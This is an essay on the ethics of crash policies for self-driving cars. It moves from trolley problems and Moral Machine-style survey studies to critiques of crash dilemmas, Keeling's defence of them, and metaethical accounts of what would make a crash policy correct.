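# Self-driving cars and metaethics: the questions that crash dilemmas leave out

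## The crash dilemma and the choice between two theories

The best-known ethical question about self-driving cars is whom a car should hit when a crash is unavoidable. Software steers and brakes such a car, so its makers have to decide in advance how it will behave in an emergency. Nyholm (2018) explains why in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*. The cars are heavy and fast, and they share the road with pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers whose movements nobody can fully predict. Sometimes a car will be unable to stop, and a person asked to take over would often react too late. A crash policy is the rule or learned behaviour by which all cars of a kind distribute harm or risk. Most public argument about crash policies has concerned crash dilemmas, cases in which a self-driving car must harm someone and has only a few ways to act, usually two. People usually answer these dilemmas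 by choosing between two moral theories, utilitarianism and deontology.

Driverless cars are now an ordinary sight in some cities. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By then, its service had reached 14 US cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By October, the Chinese company Baidu was running or testing its Apollo Go cars in 30 cities and had a commercial driverless service in Dubai (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*).

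### Switch and Footbridge

The crash dilemma descends from thought experiments about runaway trolleys. In Switch, a trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Footbridge, the bystander is on a bridge over the track, next to a very heavy man, and can stop the trolley only by pushing him into its path. In both cases, one person dies and five live if the bystander acts. Yet people commonly say that the bystander may throw the switch but may not push the man. The trolley problem is to explain why.

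Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one with the best total result for everyone affected. Other things being equal, a utilitarian throws the switch, and also pushes the man if the facts are as the story describes them. Deontology is the family of theories according to which some acts are wrong even when they would lead to a better result. Deontologists typically forbid the push and allow the switch, but they disagree about why, and that disagreement matters when the dilemma involves a car instead of a trolley.

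The British philosopher Philippa Foot started the discussion with a slightly different story in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). She imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track with five workmen onto a track with one. She compared him with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot thought it obvious that the driver should steer towards the one and that the judge must not frame anybody, and she wanted to find the principle that explains the difference.

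One possible explanation was the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is sometimes permissible to cause, as a foreseen side effect, something it would be wrong to aim at. The driver would be glad if the workman escaped, whereas the judge needs his man to die. Foot rejected this explanation with another case. A hospital could save five patients by making a certain gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom the staff cannot move. Nobody aims at the sixth patient's death, but making the gas still seems wrong. Foot's own explanation was that negative duties, such as the duty not to injure people, are stricter than positive duties to help them. The judge would be injuring one person to help five. The tram driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should do the least injury he can.

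The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson challenged that answer with a version in which the driver has fainted and a passer-by stands at the switch. If the passer-by does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody. He must therefore leave the switch alone if killing one is worse than letting five die, but Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, thought that he may throw it. She explained that he makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, and that the means he uses do not themselves infringe the one person's rights. Shoving a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt, whereas turning a trolley wrongs nobody if it happens to miss.

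She also tested Immanuel Kant's idea that the wrong lies in treating a person merely as a means. If an agent uses the one person only when the rescue would have failed without that person there, the idea seems to separate Switch from Footbridge. Thomson then bent the side track into a loop that leads back towards the five, so that the one person's body stops the trolley. The bystander now needs him there, but Thomson could not believe that an extra stretch of track made it wrong to turn the trolley. She admitted that it was not clear to her why morality should allow people to redirect a threat in this way when it forbids so many other ways of killing one to save five.

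### From trolleys to cars

In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) traces the comparison between driverless vehicles and the trolley problem to 1996, when the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance. Its programmers had to decide whether it would rush dying patients to hospital even if that meant hitting pedestrians. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen made the comparison for driverless trains in 2009. Newspapers applied it to cars around 2015, and an online survey called the Moral Machine later put such dilemmas to millions of people.

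In a typical version, a car with five passengers is heading for a large obstacle. They will die unless it swerves onto the pavement, where it will kill one pedestrian. In the reverse case, one passenger is in the car and five people are on the pavement, and the car can spare the five only by letting its passenger die. That passenger may also have bought the car, a complication that Foot's and Thomson's stories lack.

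Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) studied this complication in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. Between June and November 2015, they ran six online surveys with 1,928 US residents recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In the first survey, 76% of respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval fell to 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

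The same people were reluctant to buy the car they approved of. When respondents imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car was 50 on a 100-point scale if it protected its passengers and 19 if it minimised casualties. Average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, and the median likelihood of buying a car dropped from 59 without such regulation to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues called this a social dilemma, since each person gains by riding in a protective car while preferring that everybody else ride in a self-sacrificing one. They warned that a rule requiring cars to minimise casualties could increase deaths overall by putting people off a safer technology.

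These figures come from surveys done in 2015, and the researchers themselves described the purchase gap as public sentiment at the beginning of a new issue, with no guarantee that it would last. They wrote that experimental cars had driven thousands of miles on real roads; by Hubbard's figures, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Many riders now hail a car that a company owns, so a question about buying one no longer fits their situation very well. People may well still praise one kind of car and choose another for themselves, but the 2015 surveys cannot show that they do.

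The warning about adoption also casts doubt on the phrase "utilitarian car", which was used in the surveys for a car that minimises casualties in each crash. Nyholm points out that a clever utilitarian might reject such a car. Suppose that, if each did all the driving in a region, human drivers would cause 1,000 deaths a year, passenger-protecting cars 100, and casualty-minimising cars 90. If people accept the protective cars for 60% of driving and drive themselves the rest of the time, the yearly toll is 400 + 60 = 460. If they accept the casualty-minimising cars for only 30%, it is 700 + 27 = 727. The casualty-minimising cars would have to do just over 59% of the driving to match the lower toll. On these assumptions, a utilitarian regulator would choose the protective car, even though it may not minimise casualties in a given crash.

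### The boy and the adult

Counting deaths doesn't help when each option kills the same number of people. Suppose a car's brakes fail as it nears a crossing, and only two people are in danger. The car will kill a boy crossing against the signal if it stays on course, or an adult crossing with the signal if it swerves.

A utilitarian who counts only deaths will find the two options equally bad, and needs a further view about what makes a death bad. Perhaps it is the loss of future life. If the boy is 8, the adult is 48 and both could expect to reach 80, then 72 years of life are lost if the car stays on course and 32 if it swerves, so it should swerve. But other people's grief and hardship are also harms, and the adult may have three children to support.

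The policy also affects everyone who hears of it. Suppose this situation arises ten times in a decade, so that swerving saves 400 years of life. If people come to trust crossings less because a car may steer into those who obey the signal, and thirteen more 48-year-olds die over the decade as a result, the loss is 416 years and the utilitarian has to reverse the ranking of the options. The figure of thirteen is invented, and whether anything like it would happen is a factual question that can't be settled by moral theory.

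Deontologists also have difficulty with this case, because their answer depends largely on whether the car resembles Foot's tram driver or Thomson's bystander. If it resembles the driver, it injures someone whichever way it goes, and the instruction to do the least injury favors neither choice because one person dies either way. If it resembles the bystander, staying on course merely lets the boy die, while swerving kills the adult. Thomson's permission to redirect a threat covers only making it fall on fewer people, so the car should stay on course. Kant's ban on using people does not decide the case. Swerving would save the boy just as well if the adult were not there, so it uses nobody by the test that Thomson considered.

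Legality seems to favour the adult, since the signal entitles him to be where he is. Nyholm reports arguments by Kamm and by Antti Kauppinen that a person responsible for creating a dangerous situation can be liable to bear more of the risk. That is plausible for a reckless adult, but much less so for an eight-year-old. A deontologist might hold that children are owed special protection, but would still have to explain why that protection extends to killing a bystander to save the child. Another deontologist might hold that the two have equal claims whatever the signal shows, and let the software pick at random. There is some precedent for this, as Thomson thought the philosopher John Taurek might toss a coin even between five lives and one.

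Two utilitarians can therefore give opposite instructions to the same car, as can two deontologists, and a utilitarian may agree with a deontologist. If an official orders a "utilitarian" or "deontological" car, the engineers still need to know whether age counts, whether breaking a traffic rule weakens a person's claim to protection, and whether harm means deaths, years of life or violated rights.

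### Questions that come before the choice

All of this belongs to normative ethics, the study of which acts are right or wrong. Metaethics is the study of what moral judgements are, whether they can be true, and what would make them true. Two engineers might argue over the crossing, one saying the car should swerve because the boy has more life to lose, and the other that it should stay on course because the adult has done nothing wrong. Their disagreement is in normative ethics. A colleague who asks whether there is any fact for them to be right about, or whether each is only voicing an attitude, is asking a metaethical question. Choosing a theory does not answer that question, because both utilitarians and deontologists can be moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or feels about them, or anti-realists, who deny this.

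Anyone who has to set or judge a crash policy meets several questions before the choice between the two theories, and going straight to that choice means taking the answers for granted:

- Is this the right question? The failed brakes, or the car's speed as it neared the crossing, may deserve more attention than the direction of the swerve.
- What would make an answer correct? The engineers may be trying to discover something, or they may be negotiating.
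- Does the answer hold everywhere? A company based in China already runs driverless cars in Dubai.
- Whose values does the policy use? Americans answering a survey for 25 cents are one possible source, and an odd one for the rest of the world.
- Is any principle absolute? "Never steer into someone who is crossing lawfully" sounds firm while one boy is in the road, and less firm with thirty.
- Who may choose? Buyers, manufacturers and governments could each set the policy, and the people on the crossing may have had no say.
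- What should happen if doubt remains? The cars are already on the road, and their software will do something when the brakes fail, whether or not anyone has settled the theory.

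## Checking what the forced choice leaves out

The boy and adult case takes two sentences to describe, and they settle most of what an engineer would want to discuss. The brakes have already failed, only two manoeuvres remain, and somebody dies whichever the car makes. Other crash dilemmas are equally simple. That suits some purposes, but an official who uses an answer from one should know what the format fixed in advance.

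### What the format fixes in advance

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends the use of trolley cases and defines them by four conditions: the car must choose between two actions, the outcome of each action is known in advance, each action spreads benefits and burdens over at least two parties, and neither action can satisfy all of them. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, quotes a longer list of their features by the law professor Barbara Fried. On Fried's list, the people who act are individuals and not institutions, the possible victims are usually identifiable and close at hand, the decision happens only once, and readers seldom have to consider the results of applying the same principle to a large number of cases.

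The boy and adult case allows only two options, staying on course or swerving. A real car might still be able to slow down with its motor, sound its horn or scrape along a kerb. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that cars should brake by default in a crash and not take evasive action. That option is unavailable in this case because the brakes don't work.

The story also includes information that a real car would not have. A real car can only estimate where the boy will be in a second, and its classification of him as a boy may be uncertain. The Moral Machine's designers conceded this about their own survey. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues, 2023) quotes them calling perfect recognition and perfect prediction "technologically unrealistic" but necessary to keep the project manageable.

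A crash dilemma covers a single moment, after the brakes have failed. By then somebody has chosen how often to service the brakes, whether the car tests them before each trip, and how fast it approaches a crossing. A company has also chosen, months earlier and perhaps under a regulator's rules, what thousands of cars will do in a crash, although the dilemma describes the car as choosing, as a driver might.

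Finally, the story mentions only two differences between the people, their age and the signal. Jaques, in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that people given so little information will latch on to whatever features the question mentions. The Moral Machine identified some characters as doctors, businesspeople, homeless people or criminals, often with no other information. Jaques points out that these labels reveal very little about anyone's value to society. Many homeless people are combat veterans, and the doctor Larry Nassar molested hundreds of young gymnasts. A car could not tell from the road who is a doctor or a criminal, but a survey that makes such labels the only difference between two people suggests to its users that they matter.

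### A rule for every car

Jaques regards the labels as a lesser fault. Her main objection is that crash dilemmas have people judge one driver's act instead of a rule. In her words, "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". An answer that seems acceptable in a single case may make a bad rule, because people learn what the cars do and change their behaviour, and because the same people may lose out every time. She would therefore ask what the world would be like if all the cars followed the rule.

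Sparing a child over an old person may look reasonable in one crash, but Jaques imagines it as a rule in a supermarket car park. Children could run about safely, while cars swerving to avoid them would almost certainly run over elderly shoppers. Old people would in effect lose access to a place they have as much right to use as anyone else.

Suppose instead that cars must avoid anyone in the road, even by swerving onto the pavement. Walking in the road would then be safer than walking on the pavement, so pedestrians would do it. One could try to fix the rule by not protecting jaywalkers, people who cross the road illegally. That too may seem fair in a single crash, but Jaques says that as a policy it amounts to a death penalty for jaywalking. She adds that in places like Manhattan, people who never jaywalk may not get across the street at all.

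The car park example exaggerates the danger. Cars in a car park move slowly and can nearly always stop, so a rule that operates only when a car can't stop would seldom send one towards an elderly shopper. The complaint about fairness remains, since any extra risk would fall on the same group each time. The jaywalking argument also weakens when someone else must die instead. If the car spares the boy, it kills an adult who has committed no offence. Neither deserves to die, but there may be reasons for following the signal that have nothing to do with desert, such as letting people know where they are safe.

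Jaques is more convincing on what a policy-maker can change. A city can put up guardrails, provide enough crosswalks in the right places and keep the sightlines around them clear. For the conflicts that remain, she suggests the right rule may leave the outcome to chance, because luck has already played a large part in them. Someone who took this approach to the boy and the adult would ask why a car with failing brakes was on the road, and why it was going so fast near a crossing, before asking which of the two it should hit.

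### Driving as a series of decisions

Roff's objection concerns the way a car makes decisions. In 2018 she expected self-driving cars to use something like a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly while uncertain about its exact situation. The model has a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, and a numerical reward or penalty that depends on what happens. At each step the car uses sensor readings, which may be late or incomplete, to update its belief, which is the probability it assigns to each state. A policy assigns an action to each belief. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

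Suppose a car estimates a 2% probability that a pedestrian will step off the kerb (the figures here are invented). She then turns her head towards the road, which 60% of people do when they are about to step out and 10% do when they are not. The probability rises to 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.098), or about 11%, and the car slows down. A fraction of a second later it has new readings and decides again, without having faced a choice between two known deaths at any point.

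Roff also argues that to train a car on crash dilemmas, engineers would need to put it through hundreds or perhaps thousands of practice runs and specify beforehand which outcomes counted as right. She mentions researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who let a flying robot crash more than 11,500 times so that it would learn to navigate. Failure is obvious in flying, but people disagree about the right answer to a crash dilemma, and practice can't supply one. Today's cars may run on software very different from what Roff described, but her point applies to any system that acts repeatedly on uncertain readings.

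The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich came to a similar view while working with engineers at Stanford's Center for Automotive Research. In a 2018 article in The Conversation, he recalled that he had expected to discuss whether a car should protect its passengers or pedestrians, but that the engineers spent their meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk. "Algorithms become policy," he wrote, because engineers have to specify what human drivers do by feel, and their decision then governs every car.

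Himmelreich observed that a car moving faster than walking pace cannot be guaranteed to avoid a child who runs out at the last second. Walking pace is far too slow for people who need to get somewhere, so someone has to decide how much safety to trade for mobility. Having the cars imitate human drivers would also be a decision, and it would copy human faults. Himmelreich cited research in Portland that found that twice as many cars passed Black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white pedestrians, and that the Black pedestrians waited a third longer.

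### Two seconds at the crosswalk

In an invented example of such a decision, a fleet makes 100 million crosswalk approaches a year, and three pedestrians a year die in them. The engineers could make the cars approach more slowly, which would add 2 seconds to each approach and cut the deaths to one a year. The added delay would total 200 million seconds a year, or about 55,600 hours, which is about 27,800 hours for each life saved.

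Crash dilemmas don't raise the question of whether cars should slow down at crosswalks. No single approach to a crosswalk is a choice between two deaths, and nobody can say in advance which pedestrians will live because the cars slowed down. Slowing down lowers the risk on each approach from 3 in 100 million to 1 in 100 million. It also takes up passengers' time, which the dilemmas leave out. Yet more is at stake here than in the boy and adult case. If that case arises ten times in a decade, as the earlier example supposed, the direction of the swerve changes who dies but not how many. Slowing down at crosswalks would save twenty people over the same decade.

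Someone who has settled on a moral theory must still work out how fast the cars should go. A utilitarian might begin by comparing time with time. If each of the two pedestrians would otherwise have lived for another 40 years, slowing down saves about 701,000 hours of life and causes 55,600 hours of delay, so the case for it seems clear. Suppose that a further 2 seconds would cut the deaths only from 1 a year to 0.9. That would save four years of life, or about 35,000 hours, for another 55,600 hours of delay, and the utilitarian should refuse. But a passenger can read or sleep in a driverless car. If an hour of delay is only half as bad as an hour of lost life, the extra delay is equivalent to losing 27,800 hours of life, and the further slowdown is worthwhile.

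Deontologists have no ready answer either. A rule against killing does not distinguish between the two speeds, because a car that hits a pedestrian may kill her at either, and a rule against any risk of killing would rule out driving. One deontologist might compare people's complaints one by one and refuse to add up small losses. A passenger who goes through ten crosswalks a day would lose about two hours a year, which is far less than a death, so the cars should slow down. By the same reasoning, they should keep slowing down until they reach walking pace or nobody dies. Another deontologist might compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will be hit. Each pedestrian then has only a tiny risk to complain of, and may be a passenger herself on other days, so the higher speed may be acceptable.

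Researchers have nonetheless put much of their effort into choosing theories. Poszler (2024), in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, reprints a review of the field that she and three colleagues published in 2023. According to the review, earlier work centred on variations of the trolley problem. Scholars tried to apply utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. Some turned to risk ethics, which deals with how people may impose and share risks and therefore comes closest to the crosswalk question. They did not agree on which theory to prefer. Hölzer highlights the review's finding that most of the publications did not address technical implementation.

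### How the format changes the answers

The Moral Machine appeared to show that people wanted cars to favour some kinds of people over others. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this was partly because users could not choose equal treatment. They tested this on 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population. One group of 1,129 had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other 1,223 could also answer that cars should treat both equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save the women, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment.

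The third option may have been popular because it did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore reworded it for 843 Americans to state that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). Respondents were more evenly divided over lawfulness, with 53.1% wanting cars to spare people who obeyed the law.

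In another study, 993 people chose between two cars. One based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger, while the other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of participants. This result is less relevant to the case of the boy and the adult than it seems, because neither car matched the views of someone who wanted to protect children but didn't care about status.

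Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, the team behind the Moral Machine, replied to Bigman and Gray in the same issue of *Nature*. They agreed that the method of measurement can affect the result, but pointed out that one could equally well describe "treating lives equally" as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much less attractive. On half of the questions, support for equality had fallen by 16 to 27 percentage points between Bigman and Gray's first wording and their second.

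Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders that Moral Machine users could set for each feature after thirteen dilemmas. The midpoint meant that the feature should make no difference. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the preferences for saving younger people and people who crossed legally remained strong. For gender and fitness, the most common setting was the midpoint. The settings clearly differed from the earlier choices only for social status. Users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas, but most often set this slider to the midpoint. This evidence is useful, though the users were volunteers and each slider started from an estimate based on that user's own answers, which may have discouraged large changes. The pattern was similar when the researchers looked only at sliders that users had moved.

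A car can't follow the instruction "treat them equally", since it must still hit either the boy or the adult. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore replaced the phrase with definite rules that ignore personal features. In different versions of each dilemma, the third option was to stay on course, to choose at random or to alternate between victims. Their 102 participants picked the impartial option 68% of the time. They chose it most often when it meant staying on course (76%), followed by random choice (67%) and alternation (61%). But when the choice was between a child and an elderly person, only 41% wanted impartiality, and the rest wanted to save the child.

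| Third option | Chose to ignore gender | Chose to ignore age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally (Bigman and Gray) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide whom to kill without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Few people want gender to count, however the researchers put the question. But an official who asked whether cars should ignore age could get a comfortable majority for either answer by changing the third option. The samples also differed, and the last was small, so wording may not explain all of the fall.

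Tolmeijer and colleagues changed the format in other ways. In November 2021 they gave 406 people eight dilemmas in which a car could either continue towards pedestrians or swerve and endanger its passengers. Respondents could answer that they had no preference, and 198 had only 15 seconds for each dilemma. Of the 3,158 answers, 62.5% favoured swerving, 18.6% favoured continuing and 18.9% expressed no preference. By the researchers' counts, swerving made up 60.8% of the answers without a time limit and 64.4% with one, a small effect that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). Whether people saw the scene as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer made no significant difference.

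Given an extra option, people in Tolmeijer and colleagues' study declined to state a preference almost one time in five. A forced choice would have counted each of those answers as a preference. Tolmeijer and colleagues also concluded that the extra option had changed people's responses considerably, but they can't really show this because no group answered the same dilemmas with only two options.

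The selection of dilemmas might also affect what the public thinks of the cars. In *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, Furey and Hill (2020) complain that the Moral Machine includes only cases in which saving the most lives seems right. They describe a car that must crash into one of two vehicles, whose passengers differ only in that one is wearing a seatbelt. Maximising survivors means hitting the person with the seatbelt, which seems to penalise prudence. In another of their cases, diverting a trolley from five strangers would kill one's own four children, and most people would think it permissible to leave the trolley alone. Furey and Hill believe that the public, having seen only cases that favour saving the most lives, wrongly supposes that a moral car cannot also protect its owner's family. They hold the project largely responsible for this,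 and expect the resulting resistance to cause deaths by delaying a safer technology.

Furey and Hill offer no measurement of that resistance, and the timing contradicts part of their charge. In 2015, a year before the Moral Machine began, Bonnefon and colleagues had already found the gap between the cars people praised and the cars they would buy, so the project may have spread the idea but cannot have created it. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that framing matters to acceptance. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's average willingness to use a self-driving car was 0.43 after descriptions that stressed crashes, and 0.69 after descriptions that covered its benefits and compared its crash record with that of human drivers. But everybody read the descriptions in the same order, and the framing concerned crash statistics rather than moral dilemmas, so the result supports Furey and Hill only indirectly.

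### Keeling's defence of the dilemmas

Keeling thinks that many critics have mistaken what crash dilemmas are for. He answers the argument that such cases are not going to happen, the argument that they differ morally from real crashes, and the argument that cars could not reason about them. (He also answers a political argument of Himmelreich's, which concerns who should choose the policy.)

Dilemmas might happen occasionally. Keeling mentions a car on a two-lane bridge that must hit either an oncoming bus or the side of the bridge. Himmelreich had argued, however, that a car is unlikely to face a dilemma at speeds low enough for it to make a meaningful choice, and is unlikely to have enough control at speeds high enough for a dilemma to arise. Keeling grants this for the sake of argument but denies that it makes the cases irrelevant. The ideal gas law describes gases whose particles take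 up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gases exist, but chemists can still use the law to learn a good deal about real ones. In the same way, an unrealistic crash case may show how one property of an act affects whether the act is permissible.

In Keeling's example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians. If the car accelerates into him, he will die and they will be unhurt. Julian De Freitas and two colleagues had made avoiding harm the chief aim of safe driving, for both people and computers. Keeling replies that if harm were all that mattered, the car would be obliged to kill the motorcyclist. He finds it more plausible that the car is permitted to brake, and infers that doing harm differs morally from allowing it. This conclusion would bear on the design of cars even if no car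 ever faced this situation.

The comparison with physics makes the dilemmas look a little better than they are. Chemists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal gas law, and they know the law is inaccurate at high pressure. Philosophers have no comparable way to check a moral intuition. Hölzer notes that Thomson herself eventually gave up the judgement that the bystander may turn the trolley, though much of the debate had relied on it.

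The argument from moral difference has a simple form, which is that dilemmas leave out such things as who caused the danger and what a manufacturer owes its passengers. Keeling replies that the discovery of a further consideration does not make the others irrelevant. A stronger form, which he takes from Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, is that reasoning about risks differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Here he appeals to the standard formula for decisions under risk. The car should choose the act for which this sum is highest:

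Σ cr(ωᵢ) · u(xᵢ)

Each ωᵢ is a way the world might be, cr(ωᵢ) is the car's degree of belief that the world is that way, xᵢ is the act's outcome in that case, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of that outcome. Sensors and statistics can supply the probabilities but not the moral values, which Keeling thinks crash dilemmas can help with.

The boy and adult case supports his point. Suppose that the boy has a 50% chance of jumping clear if the car stays on course, and that swerving has an 80% chance of killing the adult. If every death counts as −1, staying on course scores −0.5 and swerving scores −0.8, so the car should stay on course. If deaths count by the years of life lost, 72 for the boy and 32 for the adult, staying scores −36 and swerving scores −25.6, so the car should swerve. If killing someone by swerving is also 1.5 times as bad as letting someone die, swerving scores −38.4, and the car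 should stay on course. All three calculations use the same invented probabilities.

Even so, Keeling's reply doesn't apply to the crosswalk case. The distinction between killing and letting die doesn't help engineers choose between two speeds, because the car would be doing the killing if someone died at either one. The engineers need to know how much delay a small reduction in risk is worth, and they can't learn that from cases in which every option is certain to kill someone.

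The remaining technical argument is that crash dilemmas suit software that follows explicit rules, whereas self-driving cars rely heavily on neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data. Keeling accepts this as a decisive objection to crash-optimisation algorithms, which take a dilemma as input and return the permissible acts. One such algorithm, by the philosopher Derek Leben, compares everyone's chances of survival and picks the act that gives the worst-placed person the best chance, but a real car may not be able to detect how many people are involved.

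Keeling defends the use of dilemmas by distinguishing a decision procedure, which is a method of choosing, from a criterion of rightness, which explains why a choice is right. Philosophers can use dilemmas to look for the criterion, and engineers can take it into account in their designs without any car having to reason about trolley problems. His example is a principle from Frances Kamm, which may permit an act that kills one person if the event that kills him also saves a greater number, but forbids killing him merely as a means to saving them. The principle would not permit swerving into the adult, since that would save only one person.

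These replies refute the claim that crash dilemmas are irrelevant because they are rare or because real crashes involve risk. They do not justify how much attention the dilemmas receive, when a change of two seconds at crosswalks might save more people than any rule about swerving. The survey evidence does little to undermine Keeling's own method, because he compares pairs of cases to find the reason behind a judgement rather than counting responses. The evidence is a serious problem for anyone who wants to derive a policy from a forced-choice survey.

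Jaques's objection holds up best. Keeling looks for the properties that make a single act right, but a rule can change where people walk and put the same group at risk year after year, and these effects can't be seen in any one swerve. He could add them to the list of things that matter, but he wouldn't have found them through a crash dilemma. A regulator could agree with him about the motorcyclist and still have good reason to start with approach speeds, brake tests and sightlines. If a car still heads toward the boy and the adult, it will matter whether killing someone the car would otherwise have missed makes swerving worse than staying on course. Keeling treats people's intuitions about such cases as evidence, which assumes there is something they can be evidence of.

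## Saying what would make a crash policy morally correct

Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, intuitions about crashes are evidence of. Suppose a policy says that a car that can't stop should stay on course when the same number of people will die whatever it does. In the boy and adult case, a car following this policy kills the boy. An official approves the policy and announces that it is right. The meaning of her claim, and what could show it to be mistaken, depend on the status of moral principles.

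### Four accounts of "this policy is right"

A moral realist thinks the official is making a factual claim. *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* (Frank and Klincewicz, 2016) compares realist moral theories to scientific theories, which are also meant to describe the world correctly. On this view, the policy could be wrong even if every passenger, pedestrian and regulator approved of it.

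No instrument detects rightness, so realists need another kind of evidence. Many rely on reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles, her judgements about particular cases and her factual beliefs until they fit together. The official may also believe that a driver should do almost anything to avoid a child, and may learn that pedestrians would trust crossings just as much if cars swerved. Both count against her policy, so she has to revise it or give up another belief. But beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be false, as the statements in a novel can.

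Constructivists agree that the official may be right or wrong, but they think a moral principle is correct because a suitable procedure would produce it. They disagree about the procedure, and Christine Korsgaard, following Kant, looks to what people commit themselves to by acting for reasons at all. Others use T. M. Scanlon's test and ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject. The evidence would be whatever shows what people would accept under the procedure's conditions.

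Suppose the procedure is to ask what someone would choose if she had an equal chance of being the boy or the adult. If she wants as many further years of life as possible, staying on course offers her 0.5 × 32 = 16 years on average and swerving offers 0.5 × 72 = 36, so she would reject the official's policy. If she cares only about surviving the crash, her chance is 50% either way and the procedure gives no answer. Under Scanlon's test, she would instead compare the two people's objections. The adult can say that the car was going to miss him and that he had obeyed the signal, while the boy can say that he stands to lose more. Constructivists therefore have to defend one procedure over the others, and they can't do so by saying it is the best at finding the moral facts, because that would make them realists.

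An expressivist thinks the official has expressed an attitude, such as approval of cars that stay on course, and has not described anything. This would explain why two engineers can agree on every fact about the crossing and still disagree, and why people who call a policy wrong usually want to stop it. Frank and Klincewicz counter with a problem that Peter Geach raised. An engineer might reason, "If swerving into the adult is wrong, then programming a car to do it is wrong. Swerving into the adult is wrong. So programming a car to do it is wrong." In the "if" clause he is only supposing that swerving is wrong and need not disapprove of it. If people use "wrong" merely to express disapproval, the word seems to change its meaning partway through, and the argument should fail. One answer, which Allan Gibbard developed, treats moral judgements as something like plans, which can conflict even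 though they are neither true nor false.

For an expressivist, nothing is evidence of rightness in the way that skid marks are evidence of speed, but the official can still have reasons to change her mind. She may learn that young children often misjudge the speed of a car, or notice that her approval conflicts with something else she plans to do. Simon Blackburn's version of expressivism, quasi-realism, allows her to say that the policy would still be right even if everybody rejected it. She would then be expressing a further attitude, her refusal to let popularity settle the matter.

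Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie agree with realists about what the official means, but think there are no moral facts of that kind. On their view, her statement is false, and so is her opponent's statement that the policy is wrong. Evidence can still show that a policy saves lives or that the public supports it, and an error theorist may care a great deal about both, but neither makes the policy right. Some error theorists, known as fictionalists, would keep talking about right and wrong because the habit is useful.

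### What a moral machine could be for

Frank and Klincewicz argue that what engineers could hope to achieve by building an AI that makes moral judgements depends on metaethics. A realist might hope for a "moral microscope" that detects moral properties people miss. It might be free of scope insensitivity, the tendency to care less about each person as the number of people in need goes up. For an anti-realist, there are no such properties to detect, so the machine can only imitate what people do when they judge, much as a weather model takes in measurements and predicts rain. The official could use a moral microscope to find out whether the car should swerve at the crossing, but a machine that imitates human judgement would only predict what people would say about it.

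A moral microscope requires realism, but Frank and Klincewicz concede that anybody can build the weather model, whatever they believe about moral facts. They also point out that nobody could check the microscope independently. If it recommended swerving, the official could only use reflective equilibrium again, asking whether the answer fitted her other values and her judgements about other cases. If she still disagreed afterwards, she couldn't tell whether she or the machine was wrong.

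They then look for the set of metaethical assumptions that is easiest to program. It combines anti-realism with the views that moral judgements are beliefs and that they need not motivate anyone, and it comes closest to fictionalism. They acknowledge that being easy to program doesn't make up for getting morality wrong. Most of this matters less for a crash policy than for a machine that makes judgements, because a car can stay on course without believing that it should or having a moral motive to do so. The official who approves the policy still faces the question about realism.

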